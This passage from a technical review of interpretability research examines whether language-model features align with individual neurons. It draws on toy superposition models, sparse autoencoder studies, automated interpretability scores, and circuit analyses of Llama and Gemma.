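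Elhage and colleagues call a representation basis-aligned if every feature direction lies on a neuron axis, and partially basis-aligned if every feature direction has only a few nonzero entries. A partially aligned layer, like the earlier example with two neurons per feature, can satisfy the comparative claim even though an autoencoder that recovered its features perfectly would have decoder vectors off the axes. Here, one trained system has both the preference for neurons and the off-axis features. The experiment changes only the frequency of the features and keeps the architecture and the loss fixed.

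However, these results come from the best of 1,000 models, so they are limited evidence about training. They show which solutions give low loss, but a single training run might reach a different solution. Elhage and colleagues say that typical solutions were often similar to the best ones, but also that models this small were harder to optimise.

They also point out a weakness of the model. Copying the input doesn't require a hidden ReLU, so the ReLU only interferes, and training reduces its effect where possible. If the hidden neurons have adjustable offsets, training makes the offsets positive, which keeps the neurons above zero, where ReLU changes nothing. In the example above, adding 1 to both neurons turns the second feature's (−0.71, 0.71) into (0.29, 1.71). ReLU leaves this unchanged, and the output offset can cancel the added 1s. The rotated code then works as well as the aligned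 one. Even without hidden offsets, a model with enough features can imitate them by averaging over many features.

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained models on a task that needs the nonlinearity, computing the absolute value of every feature. In this task, features range from −1 to 1, and the input and output matrices are separate. The obvious solution uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a model with 3 features and 6 neurons learned this solution. They then trained a model with 100 features and 40 neurons, which is enough to compute 20 absolute values if no features share neurons. When features were common, each neuron again represented a single feature. When features were rare enough, they shared neurons, and the model computed useful approximations of the absolute values of more features than it had neurons.

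At intermediate sparsity, many neurons were pure and some were highly polysemantic, and the neurons for the most important features tended to be pure. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker activations would come from a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers have found the same pattern in language models, where many neurons look interpretable until one examines their weaker activations.

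In one of these models, two features, a and b, share a neuron. The neuron computes ReLU(2a − b/2), and its output weights are 1/2 for a and 2 for b. If a is 1 and b is absent, the neuron's value is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the output for a and a spurious 4 to the output for b. If b is −1 and a is absent, the value is 0.5, which adds the correct 1 to the output for b and only a spurious 0.25 to the output for a. A second neuron responds to positive values of a and pushes the output for b below zero, where the final ReLU removes the error. As a result, a suffers little interference, and b is lost only on the rare inputs when both are present. This solution depends on the thresholds of individual neurons, so rotating the hidden layer would break it.

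Adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations also strengthens the preference for neurons. It removes superposition from these toy models but raises the loss. Elhage and colleagues interpret the penalty as dropping features below a certain importance, especially those that don't align with neurons. With the number of neurons fixed, better alignment means that the model represents fewer features.

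### Sharing neurons when there is room for every feature

In the examples so far, features have shared neurons because there were too few for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) shows that features can also share neurons by accident, even when there are plenty of neurons. An earlier account of the project, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the main experiment in detail.

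The network is again an autoencoder with a linear hidden layer and a ReLU on the output. It encodes and decodes with the same weights, has no bias terms, and has at least as many hidden neurons as features. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. An L1 penalty of strength λ on the hidden activations distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. Without the penalty, rotating the hidden layer would not change the loss, as in the basic model of Elhage and colleagues.

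At the start, a feature's direction Wᵢ is random and spreads over all the neurons. Two pressures then act on each of its entries w. The reconstruction error makes w grow at a rate proportional to its own size, (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|w| in suitable units, while the penalty shrinks every nonzero entry at the same rate λ. Entries larger than

λ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)

therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. As the length of Wᵢ approaches 1, this threshold rises and eliminates more entries, until only one neuron is left. The neuron that wins is usually the one that had the largest entry at the start.

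Two features can start with their largest entries on the same neuron. If the entries have the same sign, the features interfere, which pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, each feature contributes negatively to the other's output. The output ReLU sets that contribution to zero, so nothing pushes the features apart. With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/m chance of starting on the same neuron and a 1/2 chance of having opposite signs, which gives about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

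Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons matched this formula fairly well. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest size and 4 at the largest, where there are 16 neurons for every feature. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons.

This is a counterexample to the conditional claim that each feature gets its own neuron as long as there are neurons to spare. The model has an explicit pressure toward sparsity in the neuron basis, which helps cause the sharing by committing each feature to a single neuron early in training. But the features that share a neuron lie exactly on its axis. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of neurons in language models, makes the general point that a neuron can be polysemantic even if each of its features uses only that neuron. This kind of incidental sharing can therefore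 explain polysemantic neurons even when there are no more features than neurons, but it can't explain latents that spread over many neurons.

The result depends heavily on the training data. No input contains two features, so two features can share a neuron with opposite signs without increasing the loss. In a comment published with *Incidental polysemanticity*, a reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features appeared independently and often enough to coincide. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They also concede that L1 penalties are not the main source of privileged bases in modern networks. They name noise in the neurons as another possible cause of incidental sharing, so the effect may not require an L1 penalty.

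### Equal loss with different alignment

Features can also spread over many neurons when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, built a network closer in shape to a transformer's MLP, which maps a narrow stream to a wider layer of neurons. A fixed random matrix compresses 512 features into 64 input dimensions. The network has to recover all 512 feature values from this input using a layer of ReLU neurons, with 1,024 neurons in the main runs. Each feature is present with probability 1/64, so an input contains eight features on average. The features are in superposition in the input, but the hidden layer in the main runs has twice as many neurons as features.

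Jermyn and colleagues scored a neuron by presenting each feature alone at strength 1 and dividing the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. They called a neuron monosemantic if its score exceeded 0.999.

Runs that differed only in learning rate (the size of the training steps) reached almost the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, 5 had two, and the remaining 4 had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to most of the features. The features in those models were therefore spread widely over the layer, although each could have had its own neuron.

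The two kinds of solution differ in their neurons' offsets, which are moderately negative for monosemantic neurons and positive for polysemantic ones. A negative offset helps because the input is crowded, so a neuron tuned to one feature also picks up interference from the others. If the features have random directions of length 1 in 64 dimensions, this interference is typically about 0.2, while a feature that is present has an average value of 0.5. The negative offset keeps most of the interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

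Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started the offsets at around −1, so that no neuron responded, then slowly raised them with a small weight decay until neurons began to respond. They switched off the decay for the second half of training so that the final model minimised the original loss. The models became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with slightly lower loss than before. Jermyn and colleagues found similar results when some features were much more common than others, and with GELU, which required a somewhat different procedure.

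On a version of the absolute-value task, more monosemantic models had lower loss. But negative starting offsets no longer led reliably to those solutions without a high learning rate or weaker weight decay. Training can therefore miss a neuron-aligned solution even when that solution has lower loss.

These results weaken the claim that a shortage of neurons fully explains off-axis features. In the low-learning-rate models, features spread across neurons even though that layer had enough neurons. But the aligned solutions performed at least as well, so spreading features out did not benefit a model with enough neurons. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the solutions sit in separate basins of the loss, meaning that training can't move from one to the other without passing through worse solutions. If so, whether features align with neurons depends on the starting weights and the training procedure.

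Even their most monosemantic models kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, as many as there were input dimensions. These neurons mainly compute a linear correction to the output. A feature with a dedicated neuron can therefore also have small entries on the polysemantic neurons, so its full direction lies slightly off the axis even though its dedicated neuron represents no other feature.

### Correlations, rarity and scale

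Most of these experiments draw the features independently, but real features often occur together. Elhage and colleagues tried six features in three pairs, where the members of a pair were always present or absent together but had different values. When the features were rare, the model stored all six as a hexagon in two dimensions, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, the model came to represent only the sum of each pair, as a single direction, and not the two members separately. The features a model represents can therefore differ from the known features in its data.

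Features can also share dimensions because they are related. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of the days of the week, which a model may place in a common subspace to represent their cyclic order. Such a feature needs several dimensions, and looking for a neuron that represents Monday alone may miss what the model computes with it. The features in the neuron experiments are unrelated numbers, so a neuron they share can't reflect such a relationship.

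The researchers also choose how rare the features are, which largely determines whether a feature gets its own neuron in the models of Elhage and colleagues. Nobody has a list of a language model's features and their frequencies. Elhage and colleagues argue that many must be very rare, since language models contain information about people who are presumably mentioned in far fewer than one in a million tokens. Based on the results above, such features should share neurons heavily. But the common features of the same model could have their own neurons, and an average over all features would hide this.

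Each of these networks has one hidden layer and copies its inputs or computes one simple function of them. In a transformer, dozens of MLPs read from and write to the same residual stream, so several layers can represent the same feature, and later layers can correct interference from earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but are much less certain that the geometric shapes and the course of training will.

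The clearest experiment on how features align with neurons also used a layer of only 5 neurons, so a feature that uses two of them covers 40% of the layer. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a code that uses a few neurons per feature from one that uses a large share of the layer. These two codes would look very different in a layer of 512 neurons.

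## Sparse autoencoders on MLP activations compared with neurons

The MLP layer of a trained language model is wide enough for researchers to distinguish these two codes, but nobody chose its features, so researchers have to estimate them, mostly with sparse autoencoders. Off-axis latents found in the MLP activations could be stronger evidence against a bias toward neurons than those found elsewhere, because the architecture privileges the neuron axes there.

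### Latents that match no neuron

The founding study is by Bricken and colleagues, who trained two copies of their one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens, with different random seeds. They recorded the MLP activations after the ReLU. They picked four latents for close study from the autoencoder with 4,096 latents. These four respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters). A short program can recognise each of these kinds of text, so they could check the latents without relying on human judgement.

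Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active, and 98% of the tokens on which its value is above 5. Removing the latent's contribution from the MLP activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding latents at a high value made the model write the matching kind of text. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on the model's predictions, so these effects are evidence that the latents match something the model uses.

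Bricken and colleagues then checked whether the autoencoder had simply found a neuron that already responded to Arabic. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those 20 was Arabic. In the latent's decoder vector, the three entries with the largest magnitude are negative, and 27 entries have a magnitude of at least 0.1. A random direction over 512 neurons would have about 12 entries that large. The vector therefore does not lie along any neuron's axis, but it has more large entries than expected by chance.

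Bricken and colleagues also searched about 40 million examples for the neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent's. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The same neuron is the closest match for the Hebrew latent, with a correlation of only 0.1, and the best match for the base64 latent has a correlation of 0.18. They suggest that languages are natural candidates for sharing a neuron because a text is rarely in two of them at once. They trusted the correlation test more than the decoder entries because, in a few earlier cases, the entries had not revealed a neuron with similar activity, perhaps because neurons differ in scale.

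The effects of these latents on the model's predictions are evidence that they match features. If they do, the strong claim that every feature has its own neuron is false.

The second transformer provides a partial test of the theorem by Yamins and Nayebi, which predicts that neurons recur across networks trained on the same task. For each latent, Bricken and colleagues found the most strongly correlated latent in an autoencoder trained on the other transformer, and they did the same for neurons. The median correlation was 0.72 for latents and 0.46 for neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the latents, because each latent had about 4,000 possible matches and each neuron had 512. The theorem also covers only the neurons that the task needs, and it assumes an exact alignment that two trained networks can only approximate. Even so, half of the neurons had no counterpart with a correlation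 above 0.46, which gives little support to the idea that training converges on the same neurons.

### How widely the typical latent spreads

Four hand-picked latents can't show what is typical. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) measured the spread of every latent that was active reasonably often. His model also had one layer, with 2,048 GELU neurons and a 512-dimensional residual stream. He trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on its MLP activations. About 60% of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000 and looked uninterpretable. He excluded these, leaving roughly 6,500.

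For each remaining latent, Nanda squared the entries of the decoder vector and computed the shares of the total that came from the largest entry and from the next nine. He called a latent dense if these ten entries together made up less than 35% of the total. If the largest made up more than 35% and the next nine less than 10%, he counted the latent as belonging to one neuron. He treated the rest as using up to about ten neurons. By these definitions, 92.1% of the latents were dense, 3.9% belonged to one neuron and 4.0% were in the third group.

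Nanda had expected many more latents to be sparse over neurons. Only a few neurons fire strongly on any given input, so decoder vectors that each cover one neuron or a small group should help reconstruct the activations. The dense latents also did not look like obvious failures of the autoencoder. Six of the first eight latents he inspected seemed interpretable, and some of those were fairly dense. But eight is a small sample, and he did not study whether density and interpretability are related.

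He also computed the kurtosis of each decoder vector's entries. For almost all latents, this kurtosis was higher than a Gaussian baseline's, which means the neuron axes are privileged even for latents he classed as dense.

The two results are compatible because latents that count as "dense" can differ widely in how concentrated their weights are. In a random direction over 2,048 neurons, the ten largest entries account for about 5% of the squared weight. A latent whose ten largest entries account for 30% is six times as concentrated and still counts as dense. If those ten entries are equal and the others are Gaussian, its kurtosis is about 20. If the ten account for only 15%, it is still about 7. A few moderately large entries can raise the kurtosis greatly even when the many small ones account for most of the squared weight, as in the earlier example of a spread-out decoder vector.

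A latent spread evenly over 29 neurons, only 1.4% of the layer, also counts as dense, because any ten of them hold just under 35% of the weight. Its kurtosis would be about 70. So the 92% figure doesn't mean that 92% of the latents spread over most of the neurons.

The kurtosis result is also weaker evidence for a bias than it may seem, because differences in scale between neurons can produce high kurtosis. Suppose every latent has a random direction, except that a tenth of the neurons vary three times as much as the others. The decoder vectors then all have their larger entries on those neurons, and their kurtosis is about 8. The axes are special in this case, but no feature is concentrated on neurons of its own. Differences in scale can't explain Nanda's most extreme latents, whose kurtosis reaches about 1,700 and which must have around 90% of their weight on one neuron. For the typical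 latent, attributing the concentration to training would require putting all neurons on the same scale and comparing the result with an untrained layer.

### Why the spread is harder to explain than off-axis placement

There are about 6,500 latents for the 2,048 neurons in Nanda's model, so at most 31% of the latents could each have their own neuron. The 3.9% he found is about 250 latents, an eighth of that maximum.

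The other latents could also have been sparse, since 2,048 neurons form about 2.1 million pairs, more than 300 per latent. In the earlier calculation, spreading each feature over about eight neurons gave most of the possible reduction in readout errors, but most of Nanda's latents are spread over many more. If training is biased toward few neurons per feature, other pressures in this model usually outweigh that bias.

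Reducing interference is probably not the main one of these. In a comment on the replication, a reader reported that the cosines between different latents had a variance of about 0.002, four times what random directions would give. The excess remained after the reader removed the latents that were sparse over neurons. Bricken and colleagues also found related latents close together, such as several for different kinds of base64 text, and suspect the latents are close because they have similar effects on the output.

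Effects on the output could also account for some of the spread. Each neuron writes one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a feature that uses a single neuron can promote only the mixture of tokens that this neuron promotes. A feature may have to combine many neurons to produce a precise effect of its own. Nobody has shown that this is why the latents spread out, but the toy models had little of this pressure because they only rebuilt or transformed their inputs.

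Nanda could not rule out that autoencoders learn noisy directions and that the true features are spread across far fewer neurons than the latents. For a feature on one neuron's axis to show up as a dense latent, however, random noise would have to make up about two thirds of the decoder vector's squared weight.

A latent could also look dense because it merges many features, each with its own neuron. For example, a latent that averages 29 such features would spread evenly over 29 neurons. If so, the narrower latents that replace it in a larger autoencoder should lie on different neuron axes, at right angles to one another. When Bricken and colleagues trained larger autoencoders, these latents instead pointed in similar directions. That counts against merging as a general explanation, although the broad latent and its replacements might share some other error.

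The down-projection in Nanda's model, like the one in Bricken and colleagues' model, discards at least three quarters of the dimensions of the MLP activations. Nanda found that a significant part of each decoder vector lies in those dimensions. Removing that part before measuring the spread would make even a perfectly aligned latent look dense, because if we remove the same dimensions from a single neuron's axis, only about a quarter of the remaining squared weight is on that neuron, on average. Many different patterns of neuron activity have the same effect on the model, and the decoder's spread depends on which of them occurs.

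Nanda also reported a bug that let the lengths of the decoder vectors drift, when he had meant to hold them at 1. The shares he measured don't depend on length, but the drift may have changed what the autoencoder learned.

His figures describe a single small model with one layer, so one MLP has to do what deeper models can divide among several. In deeper models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that early-layer features were sparse combinations of polysemantic neurons. But some broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code, seemed to have dedicated neurons, mostly in the middle layers, though the paper cautions that its methods cannot settle whether a neuron is truly monosemantic. Weight statistics suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

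That study used sparse probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a known property from a few neurons. A probe can succeed with one neuron even if the property also affects hundreds of others, whereas a decoder vector includes all those effects. A successful one-neuron probe and a dense decoder vector could therefore describe the same feature.

### What the interpretability scores compare

The claim that autoencoders outperform neurons is based on a different measure, which is how well people or language models can explain what a unit responds to. In Bricken and colleagues' study, one author rated a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. For each unit, he looked at examples and at the tokens it made more likely, and formed an explanation. He then scored the unit out of 14 based on his confidence in the explanation, its specificity, and how well it fitted the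 examples and those tokens.

Polysemantic neurons often look interpretable on their strongest examples, so he scored weak and strong activations separately. He rated 412 activation ranges from 162 units. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means he could not form any explanation for the typical neuron.

In the automated version, the language model Claude 2 wrote an explanation of each unit from up to 49 examples. In a fresh session, it then used the explanation to predict the unit's activations on about 60 other examples. Its predictions correlated better with the true activations for latents than for neurons. Claude also predicted from the explanation which tokens a unit promotes, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%.

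Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons without first making them as sparse as the latents. On randomly chosen examples, an average of 88% of a latent's activations were zero, compared with 54% of a neuron's. A neuron that is active on nearly half of all tokens is hard to describe briefly, even if it does something systematic. Specific explanations also scored higher on the human rubric, and they are easier to give for units that are rarely active.

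The size of the automated advantage also depends on how one weights the examples. The test deliberately included many tokens on which the unit was active. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the examples to match how often each kind occurs in ordinary text, many latents scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. They don't regard the reweighted score as better, because nearly all its weight falls on tokens where the latent is inactive, so even a small rate of false positives gives an otherwise good explanation a low score.

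Automated scores can also be high for uninteresting reasons. Latents from a copy of the model with shuffled weights had a higher median score for predicted activations than latents from the trained model. Many of the latents from the shuffled model responded to just one token, a pattern that is easy to explain.

Despite these problems, neurons are probably less interpretable than latents in this model, because the gap in the human ratings is so large. The more important limitation is that even a perfect comparison would not test for a bias toward sparsity in the neuron basis. In the earlier hypothetical layer with 16 features on every neuron, an autoencoder that recovered the features would beat the neurons on any of these tests, even though the layer is extremely sparse in the neuron basis. Testing for the bias requires comparing the neurons with rotated axes, and an autoencoder's latents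 are not a rotation of the neurons.

Sparse activity doesn't guarantee interpretable neurons, as Bricken and colleagues found when they trained models with only one active neuron at a time. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Only one feature occurs at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though no two features ever occur together.

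Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model according to the probability it gave to the correct token. The toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues used squared error, under which monosemantic solutions could do as well as polysemantic ones. Bricken and colleagues report that later work on more realistic tasks suggested that this equality was specific to the toy task. Neurons may therefore score low on interpretability because polysemantic neurons help a model reduce cross-entropy loss, so a low score need not mean that training spreads activity over many neurons.

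The word "monosemantic" adds to the confusion because researchers use it in different ways. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) distinguishes five criteria. A unit may fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play a single causal role, or be hard to split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, Claude's predictions of activations mainly test whether a short description exists, and dividing broad latents into narrow ones can make such a description easier to find without revealing anything new about the model.

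### Neurons made as sparse as latents

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made neurons sparser before scoring them by keeping only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token and setting the rest to zero. They tested Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A larger Llama model wrote an explanation of each unit from 40 examples, and a scorer used the explanation in two tests. In the detection test, the scorer judges whether a passage activates the unit. In the fuzzing test, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the unit. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both.

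| Units | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama, 262,000 latents, residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, 262,000 latents, MLP output | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
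| Explanations assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Going from 256 neurons to 32 helps a little in Gemma and hardly at all in Llama. The autoencoders mostly had between 30 and 70 active latents per token, so 32 neurons describe each token about as sparsely as the latents do.

When two sets of units have the same number active per token, the average unit is active less often in the larger set. With about 50 of 131,000 latents active per token, the average latent is active on 0.04% of tokens. If Paulo and colleagues scored the 14,336 MLP neurons in a layer of Gemma 2 9B, keeping 32 of them per token makes the average neuron active on 0.22% of tokens, about six times as often. The smaller Gemma autoencoder is a fairer comparison, because 40 of its 16,000 latents are active per token, so the average latent is active on about 0.25% of tokens. Its latents still score 0.73 on fuzzing, compared with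 0.62 for neurons, so the difference in sparsity seems to explain only part of the latents' advantage.

Two doubts remain about this baseline. The first is that it chooses neurons by the size of their activations. Neurons differ in scale and in how much they affect the output, so the 32 most active ones may not be the 32 that matter most on that token. Arora and colleagues object to a similar baseline used in a 2025 study of circuits (the chains of units behind a particular output). That study selected neurons by thresholding their activations, when it could have used the same gradient-based method it used to select its own units.

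The other doubt is about where in the model the neurons were recorded. Paulo and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream and on MLP outputs, but they don't specify where they recorded the neurons. If they used MLP activations, the comparison changes both the type of unit and the site. If they used the coordinates of the MLP output or the residual stream, which have no special status in the architecture, an autoencoder's latents could easily be more interpretable even in a model whose MLP neurons were all interpretable. Only the study by Bricken and colleagues clearly compares latents and neurons from the same MLP activations, and it did not match the latents and neurons for sparsity.

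Scores of this kind also depend on how well a language model can describe a pattern. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this step with an intruder test. The evaluator sees five short passages, four of which activate a latent at similar strength, and has to find the one that does not. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. People were right 65% of the time on 56 latents from a small language model, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. About one latent in seven scored below 30%.

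Across latents, human accuracy on the intruder test correlated at 0.84 with a language model's accuracy on the same test, but only at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. Fuzzing and detection, which rely on a written explanation of each latent, therefore partly measure the quality of that explanation. This could matter more for neurons than for latents if neurons tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise but not easily describe. Paulo and Belrose did not include neurons, and their autoencoders read the MLP output, so their results don't show whether it does. Arora and colleagues argue that any new method for learning dictionaries of features should be compared with MLP neurons.

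## Circuit studies in which MLP neurons are as sparse as autoencoder latents

Latents get higher interpretability scores than neurons, but each unit is scored separately. Researchers can also count how many units it takes to reproduce a particular model behaviour. If latents are closer than neurons to the pieces the model computes with, this should take far fewer latents than neurons. Arora and colleagues tested this and found that neurons did about as well as latents when they read the neurons from the MLP activations and used a good method to choose them.

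### How to score a circuit

A circuit is a small set of units, together with the connections between them, that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after a subject like "The parents". Each input has a partner with the opposite grammatical number, such as "The parent". The harder of the four sentence templates put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, the researchers used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 held-out pairs to test it. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the latents came from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model.

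The quantity to explain, m, is the score (logit) that the model gives the correct verb form minus the score it gives the wrong one. To test a circuit C, Arora and colleagues run the model while holding every unit outside C at its average value over the dataset. This is called mean ablation. Write m(C) for the average result of that run, m(M) for the intact model, m(∅) for a run with all units held at their averages, and m(not C) for a run with only the circuit's own units held. Then

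faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(not C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the preference for the correct verb is 4 in the intact model and 0 in the fully ablated model. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit still has a preference of 0.4, the circuit's completeness is 0.1, so units outside the circuit can produce a small part of the preference without it.

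Both measures are ratios of averages, so a circuit can have a faithfulness of 1 even if it overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others. Mean ablation preserves whatever is the same in every sentence, such as the expectation that a verb comes next, so the circuit has to supply only what varies. In this task, that is mainly whether the subject is singular or plural.

### Reading the activations instead of the output

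Arora and colleagues gave each unit an attribution score, which estimates how much the unit contributes to m, and kept the units with the highest scores. They began with a standard method called integrated gradients. It moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original sentence, averages the gradient of m over those steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in activation.

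Earlier circuit studies treated the coordinates of the MLP output as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the MLP activations instead and found circuits about 100 times smaller with the same faithfulness and completeness.

A difference of this size is not surprising. Each neuron in this model writes a vector with 4,096 coordinates to the residual stream. If that vector points in a random direction, its 500 or so largest coordinates carry only half of its squared length. The effect of a single unit in the MLP activations can therefore be spread over hundreds of units in the MLP output.

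The result undermines earlier comparisons in which neurons seemed to make poor circuits, because those comparisons used coordinates with no special role in the architecture. But it provides little evidence about training, since the neurons of an untrained model also write vectors that spread over many output coordinates. Testing for a sparsity bias in the neuron basis would require rotating the MLP activations and searching for circuits again, a control that the comparisons by Arora and colleagues do not include.

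### Choosing better neurons with RelP

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than latent circuits. The remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, an attribution method that they and another group developed at about the same time.

RelP computes gradients in a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output on the given input but treats the nonlinear steps as linear. Llama's MLPs, for example, use a nonlinearity called SiLU, which multiplies its input z by a number σ(z) between 0 and 1. At z = −1.28, SiLU returns −0.28, but its slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient attributes none of that output to the input. RelP freezes σ(z) at its current value of 0.22. The slope is then also 0.22, and multiplying it by −1.28 gives the full −0.28. RelP also freezes the attention weights and the factor by which each normalisation layer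 divides.

Gated MLPs need one more rule because they multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If both are proportional to the input, their product grows with the square of the input, so the gradient times the input is twice the product. RelP halves the gradient to correct for this, which keeps the total attribution the same from layer to layer. The method needs one backward pass through the model, compared with the ten used for integrated gradients. RelP uses the simplified copy only to choose the units, and all tests of the resulting circuits use the original model.

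With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is less than 0.05% of the 458,752 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B has at each token position (32 layers of 14,336). RelP only slightly improved the circuits from SAEs on the MLP output, and it did not improve those from SAEs on the residual stream. So some of the latents' apparent advantage had come from how researchers chose the units.

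The main findings held in several variations. Neurons still made smaller circuits than the alternatives when Arora and colleagues withheld the partner sentences during selection. The ordering also stayed the same when they set ablated units to zero instead of to their averages. In Gemma 2 2B, reading the activations instead of the output again made circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons were competitive with latents in both that model and Gemma 2 9B, and using SAEs with about four times as many latents made little difference.

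The evidence for RelP itself is more mixed. On a separate benchmark that uses whole attention heads and MLPs as units, its average error tied with that of a simpler gradient method.

### Which comparison is missing

The SAEs in this study were trained on the MLP output, the attention output or the residual stream, not on the MLP activations. Comparing their latents with neurons therefore changes both the type of unit and the site, and an SAE trained on the MLP activations might produce smaller circuits than the neurons do. Bricken et al. and Nanda found off-axis latents in SAEs trained on MLP activations, so the circuit results do not contradict their findings.

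The way units were counted may also have favoured the latents. An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and Arora and colleagues allowed its reconstruction error to enter a circuit as a node, which can contain everything the SAE missed, in any number of directions. Neuron circuits have no error node, since the neurons' values are the activations themselves.

All the numerical comparisons between neurons and latents also come from one benchmark, which tests one grammatical distinction, singular versus plural. Grammatical number is among the most common properties in English text. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, common features were the most likely to get their own neurons, so a rarer property might need many more neurons.

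As with sparse probes, a circuit of 200 neurons across 32 layers could involve the same feature as a dense decoder vector. Most decoder vectors in Nanda's replication spread over many neurons in one layer, but the circuit includes only the neurons that noticeably change the choice between two verb forms.

The connections between neurons are much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and removed connections between them. They had to keep roughly 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%, which is far too many for a person to read.

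### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

To see what the neurons in a circuit do, Arora and colleagues studied a question that takes two steps: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had already traced this question in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but learn to imitate the MLPs' computation with sparse units. They found separate groups of units for the steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

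Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens, except for 12 neurons that are active on almost every input, which left 257. They hand-picked 23 of these whose automatically written descriptions looked meaningful, and sorted them into six groups that match the categories of Lindsey and colleagues.

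| Group | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | capitals in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | the word "state" in English; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | contexts that call for the name of a capital |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un", among others |

They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state.

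Scaling a single neuron can also change the model's answer. Arora and colleagues took the "say a capital" neuron with the highest attribution and scaled it on all 50 questions in their dataset. In most cases, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

The steering is good evidence that these neurons take part in the two steps, but weaker evidence that the six groups describe the whole computation, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for having meaningful descriptions and left 234 others unexplained. They also chose the steering strength separately for each group.

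The example does not support the strong claim that every feature has its own neuron. Of the two neurons in the Dallas group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to places across Texas, so the model may identify Dallas from a combination of neurons. This resembles the partially aligned layers in the toy models, and it means an SAE latent for Dallas could lie off the neuron axes even if the feature is very sparse over neurons.

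### Small circuits with polysemantic neurons

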